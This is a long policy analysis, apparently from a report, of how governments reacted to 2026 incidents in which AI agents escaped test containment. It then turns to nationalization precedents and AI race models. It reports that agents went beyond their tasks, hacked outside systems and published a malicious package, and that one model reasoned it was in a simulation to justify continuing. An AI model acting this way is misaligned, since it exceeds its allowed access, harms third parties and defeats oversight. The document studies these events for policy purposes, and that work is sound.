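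Anthropic mostly blamed the testing arrangements. It had told Claude that the machines had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Yet in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Only the newest model stopped when it realized that its target was real. AISI likewise found that agents sometimes went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to complete it properly. Mitchell is right that people made the incidents possible, but human error doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was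 real.

Some people doubted the story because OpenAI stood to gain from it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors take talk of danger as a sign of power. That makes it reasonable to suspect OpenAI's account of the incident, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in first, and the British and Australian governments had no commercial motive.

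A government that took the incidents seriously had reason to think that AI was more capable than it had assumed and harder for anyone to direct. In the earlier example of a near miss in which the operator lost control, those two changes in its view almost canceled out, so the government had little new reason to race.

### Washington

Trump's June order on voluntary testing was already in place when OpenAI made its announcement, but members of Congress, mostly Democrats, wanted the government to do more. Within two days, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for regulation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In early August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security practices, and the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional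 Scrutiny* (2026) reports congressional demands for testimony and stricter oversight.

In September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) links to a report that violators could face 20 years in prison. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. By then Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek.

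President Trump showed no sign of wanting a ban. When reporters asked him in September about the leading companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly I want to keep it that way". On a visit to Ireland, he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He had called off the signing of a mild order on testing for the same reason in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident became public.

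The companies did more to slow down than the government did. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 while it worked on security, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In September Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also reduced the pace of development and wrote that American competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The president declined to support the restraint the companies proposed, whereas the argument about a failed attempt implies that frightened governments would push companies to go faster.

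### Beijing

China's strongest official reaction came on 13 September, when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government publication that American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for stronger AI security in every area, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These models were known for their hacking skill, so Chen may have been more worried about what Americans could do with them than about agents escaping from tests. Chinese officials had also just learned of a threat to WeChat, China's most important app. Programmers in California had announced that, with help from AI, they had written a program able to compromise millions of its accounts.

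Chinese regulators had begun planning for a loss of control long before July 2026. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China described AI that might copy itself and seek power. The agency expanded that passage a year later. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines on agents, which require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior.

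A third version of the framework appeared in September 2026, on the usual yearly schedule. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) highlights the framework's statement that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", which raises the question of whether progress could outrun human control. That concern is more about AI speeding up its own development than about break-ins. In August, foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo had told the United Nations that China was speeding up its preparations for a wider AI law. The incidents may have hastened this work, but it had already started.

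Many people in China also suspected that the American warnings were meant to hold their country back. Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering", and Global Times, a state newspaper, described Anthropic's proposal to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that China feared "security" might become a tool for restricting its technology. Beria was wrong to be just as suspicious of his spies' reports on the atomic bomb, but the Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei supports export controls. Because of this suspicion, even a true warning from an American company may have little effect in Beijing.

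One prominent reaction pointed toward a race. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the dangers Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, but acknowledged the need for balance. Xu was speaking for a company, not the state. Chinese models were also already causing problems. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a test environment.

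Chinese developers even gained a little from the first incident. Hugging Face analyzed the break-in with GLM-5.2, a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Chinese companies already promote freely available models by pointing out that security teams can inspect and adapt them. A Chinese official could therefore cite the break-in both as evidence that American AI is dangerous and as a reason to use more Chinese AI.

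### The September summit

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The weekend before, their officials had discussed AI during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a line for reporting incidents. American officials announced plans for the line before the two leaders met.

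After the summit, both governments confirmed that they would create a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on AI.

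The agreement was modest. The Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs at the summit, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal agreement on AI. Berkowitz adds that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Thorbecke doubts that Beijing would answer in a crisis, because it declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it very hard to "take aggressive action together".

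Even if the two governments trusted each other, the channel would also be limited by what each of them knew. In 2026, governments often had to wait for a company to tell them about an incident. Australia heard about the Medicare break-in three months late, and two of the organizations that Claude attacked learned of the attacks from Anthropic. If an American company discovered that its agent had entered a Chinese network, the US government could not warn China until the company reported the intrusion.

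By the middle of November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the United States and China had agreed to set up the channel but had published no procedures for it and had not said when they would use it. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said that the United States had begun "important work" by establishing the dialogue, and that each side would be able to warn the other promptly. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the speech on 11 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the next exchange had not yet taken place and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

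### Australia and the European Union

Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). He also questioned OpenAI's delay in telling his government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays and worries among officials in Canberra too. This was a sharp reaction from a close American ally to a small loss, since the files were mostly dull statistics.

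The European Union has the strongest legal powers. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Reuters, summarizing the Bloomberg story, linked the plan to the companies' disclosures that their agents had hacked other systems.

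Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU had set that date in 2024, so it was a coincidence that it fell 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, and that this exemption might cover tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the act might not apply to the stage of development at which these agents broke out.

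### Racing, regulation and cooperation

Most of these responses were attempts to regulate AI or to investigate the companies, and several continued work that had begun before July.

| Response | Kind | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's refusal to support a slowdown | Racing | None visible; he held the same view in May |
| Letters and demands for testimony in Congress | Regulation | Direct |
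| Sanders–Casar bill | Regulation | Partial; other warnings about AI came in the same month |
| Chen Yixin's call for stronger security | Regulation | Probably weak; he named models known for hacking |
| China's third safety framework | Regulation | Weak; the regulator had published one each September |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Cooperation | Probably strong for the channel, weaker for the dialogue |
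| Australia's investigation | Regulation | Direct |
| EU inquiries | Regulation | Direct, under a law already in force |

The incident channel is the only new arrangement between rivals. It is hard to see why officials would have wanted a line for reporting AI incidents if there had been none that summer. But they also had other reasons to talk. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest in September, and one of the company's senior safety researchers had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said AI had become a higher priority for China for three reasons, which were the incidents, recent jumps in capability and the automation of AI development. He called the incidents "warning shots", meaning alarming events that stop short of catastrophe and might move people to act.

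The competition between the United States and China continued, but there is no public evidence that the incidents sped it up. One possible explanation is that governments saw how poorly the companies controlled their agents and decided that the technology was not yet much use as a weapon. Another is that Washington and Beijing were already competing so hard that the incidents made little difference. The second explanation fits Trump's remarks better, because he talked about winning and hardly mentioned control. Chen's article fits neither very well, because he treated American models as a danger that China should defend itself against.

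### An accident, not an attempt

Nobody in the 2026 incidents was attempting decisive action. The agents were trying to get test answers or statistics on medicines, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Foreign governments therefore had no hostile plan to fear. An attempt at decisive action would reveal what its operator was willing to do to everyone else, which would probably frighten a rival far more than a laboratory's carelessness did. In this respect, the 2026 incidents understate how strongly governments would react to such an attempt.

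The damage was also small. In the AISI case, a maintainer rejected the malicious code. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, removed the package after about an hour. The Australian portal held no sensitive records. A government has time to investigate losses this small, which it would not have if nine in ten data centers were offline. The incidents therefore resemble an early breakdown much more than a near miss, though even an early breakdown can lead a government to order copies, as happened with the German tank program of 1916.

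Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's first disclosure. Governments can make urgent decisions in that time. Stalin signed his decree on the Soviet atomic bomb project two weeks after Hiroshima. But slower changes would not be visible yet. Iran's best-known cyber attacks began two years after Stuxnet became public. Governments also announce investigations but keep weapons programs secret, so the public record of the first few months will probably show more regulation than racing.

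Which country was affected may also have mattered. The agent that opened non-public files in June happened to be looking for Australian figures, and Albanese could call Altman to complain. If it had instead opened a Chinese ministry's files, and Beijing had learned of this only in September, Chen would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's claim that it was an accident.

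## Whether governments would nationalize AI companies

During the alarms of 2026, governments tested AI models, restricted their sale and investigated their makers, but none took over an AI company. According to step 6 of the argument, this would change after a failed attempt. The United States has put an entire technology under state ownership once before, when Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

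### The Atomic Energy Act

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. It created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which became the owner of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any produced later. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private laboratories could keep smaller research facilities, but not the material they produced. The act canceled patents useful only for making bombs or their material, and inventors had 60 days to report new discoveries of that kind. Anyone who lost material or a patent was entitled to "just compensation".

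The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic energy secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or generating power from it, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. If a physicist working at home had a new idea about bombs, the idea was secret even before any official saw it. People later called this "born secret". Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that an earlier version of the bill called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality". In February 1946, while senators were working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final act allowed the death penalty for revealing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

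The secrecy also applied to allies. The British and Canadian governments had contributed technology and people to the wartime project, but the act stopped them from receiving restricted data. This caused what the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* calls a substantial rift with Britain. The act barred sharing even information about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Britain might have wanted its own bomb anyway, but the act meant it could not rely on a shared program.

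Private companies continued to run the plants. The commission could hire a contractor to produce material in a government facility, provided the contractor reported on its work, accepted frequent inspections, followed security rules and asked permission before subcontracting. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

The act is a poor precedent for seizing an industry, because there was no atomic industry to seize. The army had run the bomb project during the war, according to EBSCO's summary of the commission's history, and the government had paid for the plants. The act mainly transferred the plants from the army to the commission. Some people lost patents, and everybody lost the right to enter the business, but no company lost a product it was already selling to the public. AI companies, by contrast, have customers, investors and contracts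 all over the world.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalize an AI company would also need that authority, although Congress might grant it very quickly after a near miss.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is more useful as a guide to what Congress might write. Under a similar law for AI, the government could own the most capable models and the largest data centers, hire the current companies to operate them, and classify the methods used to train the models. Secrecy would be much harder to enforce than in 1946, because thousands of people in many countries already know most of those methods.

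### From testing to ownership

A government can control an AI company without owning it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, argues that the important questions are who holds the models, who may use them and who decides on their release. The measures below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Main legal instrument | United States by late 2026 | China by late 2026 |
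|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | US: voluntary agreements; China: registration rules | In use, but voluntary | Companies must register models before offering them to the public |
| Compulsory supply | US: Defense Production Act | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 | No known formal order; officials rely on purchasing and informal guidance |
| Security rules | US: export controls and supply-chain laws; China: cybersecurity and data laws | An 18-day ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models; the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | Cybersecurity reviews and data rules |
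| Equity stakes | Negotiated deals | A stake in the chipmaker Intel; talks with AI companies | A state fund has owned 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary since 2021 |
| Joint project | US: executive order and contracts; China: national plans | A program to use AI in science, but no known joint project to build frontier models | State-owned companies build computing capacity and work with private firms |
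| Full ownership | US: an act of Congress, with compensation | None | None of the leading private companies |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before their other business. President Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked, used the act more mildly, to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Compliance with Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary, but the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models.

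Equity stakes became a serious possibility in the same month. On 5 June Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described a much smaller proposal from Sam Altman, under which each leading company would give up a 5 percent stake.

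Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may see offering shares to the state as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of a company would lose money by shutting it down. A small stake might therefore make the state less strict, although most lists of steps toward state control place it after testing and security rules.

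The American program in the table is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, using the government's computers and data, with private companies as partners. Full government ownership of AI companies has hardly gone beyond discussion. The Cairo Review cites a reference to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning.

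### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence of how the American government treats an AI company that resists it. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A few months later it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

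On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

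Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In March he made the designation formal, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials had written after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model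 whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. The court doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating after the ban and had told Anthropic "we are very close here".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law on federal supply chains does not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic could in effect deny the Pentagon certain functions, because Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive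 acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to obey or risk the same label.

Because the laws differ, both rulings can stand, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with how the California court read the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The California court saw the ban as punishment for speech, while the appeals court saw it as a response to the company's refusal of a contract term. The refusal triggered the ban, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

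In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

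The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about dependence, whatever one thinks of its methods. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) criticized the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*. He wrote that a military cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Generals would not accept a missile whose manufacturer had to approve each target. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's two limits were in the contract from the start and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

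In this dispute the government pushed the company away instead of taking it over. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so it had little reason to seize one. It might act differently if only one company could do what it needed. There was already some sign of this in June, when the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the Pentagon still called Mythos's maker a security risk.

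### Arguments about ownership

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence was too dangerous for a startup to handle. He expected the companies to join more or less willingly, on terms like those of defense contractors, without soldiers occupying their offices. Their best researchers would move to a secure site.

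The dates he gave have not passed yet, but so far he has been about half right. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. By late 2026 intelligence agencies were using the strongest models and the government was testing new ones before release, much as he expected. But there is no public sign of a single project. The government still deals with several competing companies, and it spent much of 2026 in court against one of them.

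Aschenbrenner wanted the state involved because he feared China and the technology. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman mainly fears the companies' owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that a few "oligarchs" control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, and that outsiders can't tell whether they are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them.

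Ackerman is right that outsiders have to take a great deal on trust, but his legal plan is much weaker. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and even under the Atomic Energy Act the government paid for the little it took. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. His proposal would also give the technology to the same security agencies whose closeness to the companies alarms him, unless voters first changed who ran them.

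Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both government ownership of AI companies and partial measures such as equity stakes and profit sharing, which he treats as "soft" nationalization in the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his view, both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical ideas to develop, and he thinks they would choose worse than customers do. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

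This argument is good for ordinary products but less persuasive to people who think one badly made AI system could kill everyone. Competition works by letting many companies fail, and here a single failure might be too many. They might even count slower innovation as a benefit. But if Thierer is right that government ownership makes companies slower, a president who nationalizes them to get ahead of China may fall behind.

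Amodei's position is between these. In a November 2025 interview, he objected to a few company heads, including himself, making decisions about AI for everyone (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026). In June 2026 he told Good Morning America that the government should be able to block unsafe models "in a narrow way" (*Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). By September he preferred joint governance to control by the government alone, according to Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026).

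That is consistent with how Anthropic treated the Pentagon, since it accepted most military uses but wanted to keep some say. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would remain private. It does not settle who decides when the company and the government disagree, which was the subject of their dispute in February.

### Washington and Beijing

The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten its control in stages. The government would first demand information about new models, then require companies to get its permission for some releases, and later draw them into classified work and control some of their computing capacity. It would be likely to take ownership only if these measures failed or there was a crisis. Leading companies would end up much like defense contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state.

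According to the article, four things could speed up a government takeover: a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, or a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was an early example of a model crossing such a threshold. The agent break-ins of 2026 were a mild example of officials learning too late, since governments learned about some of them late. Neither led to a takeover, which supports the view that officials try weaker measures first.

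The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could seize China's AI companies but has less need to, because officials can already influence them through registration rules, data laws, state customers and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the companies valuable. The article therefore concludes that China is further from formal nationalization than Americans often suppose, but closer than the United States to controlling what its AI companies do. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies work as closely with the military as American ones do.

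Beijing might still take stronger measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if there was a serious safety or political incident, or if there was a threat of war over Taiwan. It might also do so if there was evidence that an American company had crossed a dangerous threshold, particularly if China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Even then, according to the article, tighter licensing and compulsory government access would likely come before state ownership. These are one analyst's forecasts, and Chinese leaders could act differently, but the record in both countries fits the forecasts so far.

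### If a company had attempted it

All these forecasts assume that the government wants something from an AI company, usually its technology. If a company had tried to disable all its rivals and failed, the government would also want to punish it and prevent another attempt. These motives would be much weaker if the government had ordered the operation. It might blame its contractor for the failure, but it would already control the system and would be unlikely to prosecute anyone for following orders.

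Punishment alone would not require nationalization. Prosecutors could charge the executives under ordinary laws against hacking and sabotage, and the police could seize computers as evidence. This would affect only the guilty company, which might close or go bankrupt. Its competitors, as victims, would have a strong claim to protection and perhaps compensation.

Security concerns would push a government further toward taking control. Officials would need to know whether the AI system was still running, whether copies existed and whether a foreign spy could steal one, and they would probably post guards at the data centers immediately. They would also ask whether other companies had systems that could do the same, so competitors that had done nothing wrong could be inspected too. Guards and inspections might be enough without nationalization, though, since a government that only wanted safety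 could have the system erased.

A government that wanted an advantage over its rivals would keep the system and need people who understood it, but the engineers who knew it best would be suspects. The United States had a similar problem in 1945 with Wernher von Braun, who had built missiles for Germany, and it hired him. An agency can also go on depending on a company it has just called dangerous, as the Pentagon did when it allowed 180 days for removing Claude.

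The courts would be less of an obstacle than they were in Anthropic's case. A secret attack on other companies would count as subversive even under Judge Henderson's narrow reading of the law. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation partly because the country was in an "active military conflict", and judges would probably be at least as reluctant to interfere the week after a near miss. But the supply-chain laws only let the government refuse to buy from a company. To take ownership of one, the president would still need approval from Congress, or the company would have to agree to sell because it was frightened or bankrupt.

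The response would also depend on how far the attempt had got. If only a plan had been exposed, prosecutions and stricter inspections would probably satisfy most officials. If the attempt had broken down early, the government might close the company, but the technology would look less worth having. If it had nearly succeeded, it would be surprising if any government left such a system in private hands, and temporary custody could easily become permanent. Nationalizing the whole industry seems less likely, at least in the United States, because the government could get most of the security it wanted by controlling the largest data centers.

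If American officials held a system that had almost disabled every competitor in the world and said they were only keeping it safe, foreign governments would find it hard to know whether to believe them. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing already read each other's controls on AI companies as preparation for military use, and state control of this system would be a far more alarming example. State control could therefore come before the race and help cause it, rather than follow from it as in step 6. The American government could reassure others by destroying the system in front of foreign inspectors, but it would have to give up the most powerful tool it had ever held and assume that nobody else was about to build another.

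## Why a convinced government might race, and why it might hold back

Suppose that a failed operation has persuaded a government that AI can be decisive, and that a rival is already racing to build it. Joining the race would give the government a chance of winning. But two hurried projects are probably more likely than one to produce a system that nobody can control.

### The racing calculation

The choice depends on six quantities:

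- V is the value to the government of winning the race.
- L is its loss if the rival wins.
- K is its cost if anybody loses control of a very capable AI system.
- q is its chance of winning if it races and nobody loses control.
- c1 is the chance that somebody loses control if only the rival races.
- c2 is the chance that somebody loses control if both race.

A government that holds back loses K if the rival loses control, and L if the rival keeps control and wins. A government that races also risks losing K, but otherwise it has a chance q of gaining V instead of losing L. Racing is better when

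(1 − c2)(qV − (1 − q)L) − c2K > −(1 − c1)L − c1K

As an invented example, let V and L both be 10, K be 100, q be 0.4 and c1 be 0.05. Holding back is then worth −14.5, and racing is worth −2 − 98c2, so the government should race if c2 is below about 0.128. If the failed operation convinces officials that twice as much is at stake, so that V and L are both 20, the threshold rises to about 0.208.

Rearranging the inequality shows how much extra risk the government should accept:

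c2 − c1 < (1 − c1) × q(V + L) / (K + qV − (1 − q)L)

In the first example, the government should accept almost 8 percentage points of extra risk, which everyone else in the world would share. If K were no larger than L, losing control would be no worse than losing to the rival, so the government should race however dangerous racing was.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." It contrasts this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton before the first atomic test. Some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million.

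Evidence that AI is dangerous favors holding back only if joining the race would add enough to the danger. The table assumes c1 starts at 5 percent and c2 is 10 percent.

| What the failed operation suggests | c1 | c2 | Race if c2 is below | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5% | 10% | 12.8% | Race |
| Twice as much is at stake | 5% | 10% | 20.8% | Race |
| Losing control is twice as likely | 10% | 20% | 17.3% | Hold back |
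| Losing control is 10 points more likely, whoever races | 15% | 20% | 21.9% | Race |
| Twice as much is at stake, and losing control is twice as likely | 10% | 20% | 25% | Race |

In the fourth case, AI is much more dangerous than officials had thought. They should still race, because most of the danger comes from the rival and would remain even if they stayed out. In the last case, the evidence that AI is powerful outweighs equally strong evidence that it is dangerous. So an operation that looked both powerful and uncontrolled could still start a race.

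Officials may also think their own engineers are more careful than the rival's. If they believe that joining the race would make a catastrophe less likely, because their safer system might come first, they will always calculate that racing is the better choice. Officials in both countries could believe their engineers are the more careful ones, and at least one side would be wrong.

### What rivals know about each other

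The calculation takes the danger of a two-sided race as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain where that danger comes from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

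A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety, s. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would already win one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so teams take more care when skill counts for more (higher μ), and less when there are more rivals (higher n) or more hatred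 (higher e).

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. If everybody knows everything, the leader looks only at the gap between itself and the second team. It chooses complete safety if the gap is at least e, and cuts corners if the gap is smaller. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all of them |
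|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the last row, where cutting corners matters more than skill and the teams are not complete enemies, it is safer for the teams to know everything than to know only their own strength.

A failed operation would reveal something about the capability of the state that attempted it, so under this model it might make a race more dangerous even if the race had already begun. But the effect would depend on what rivals learned. If they discovered that the state was far ahead, it could still be careful, but if they learned that they had almost caught up, everyone would have a reason to hurry.

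Under the model, the government's enmity in the first example of the racing calculation is (V + L)/(V + K), or about 0.18. Doubling the stakes raises it to 0.33. Proof that AI is powerful would therefore make a government more willing to join a race and less careful once it had joined.

The teams in the model cannot stay out of the race, so the model can't show whether governments would enter one. It also doesn't imply that governments should hide everything. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which governments need to agree to stop.

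### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* starts from what supporters of a race believe, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. It argues that if these beliefs are true, a state that races has to get past three dangers, any of which could make it lose what it hoped to protect.

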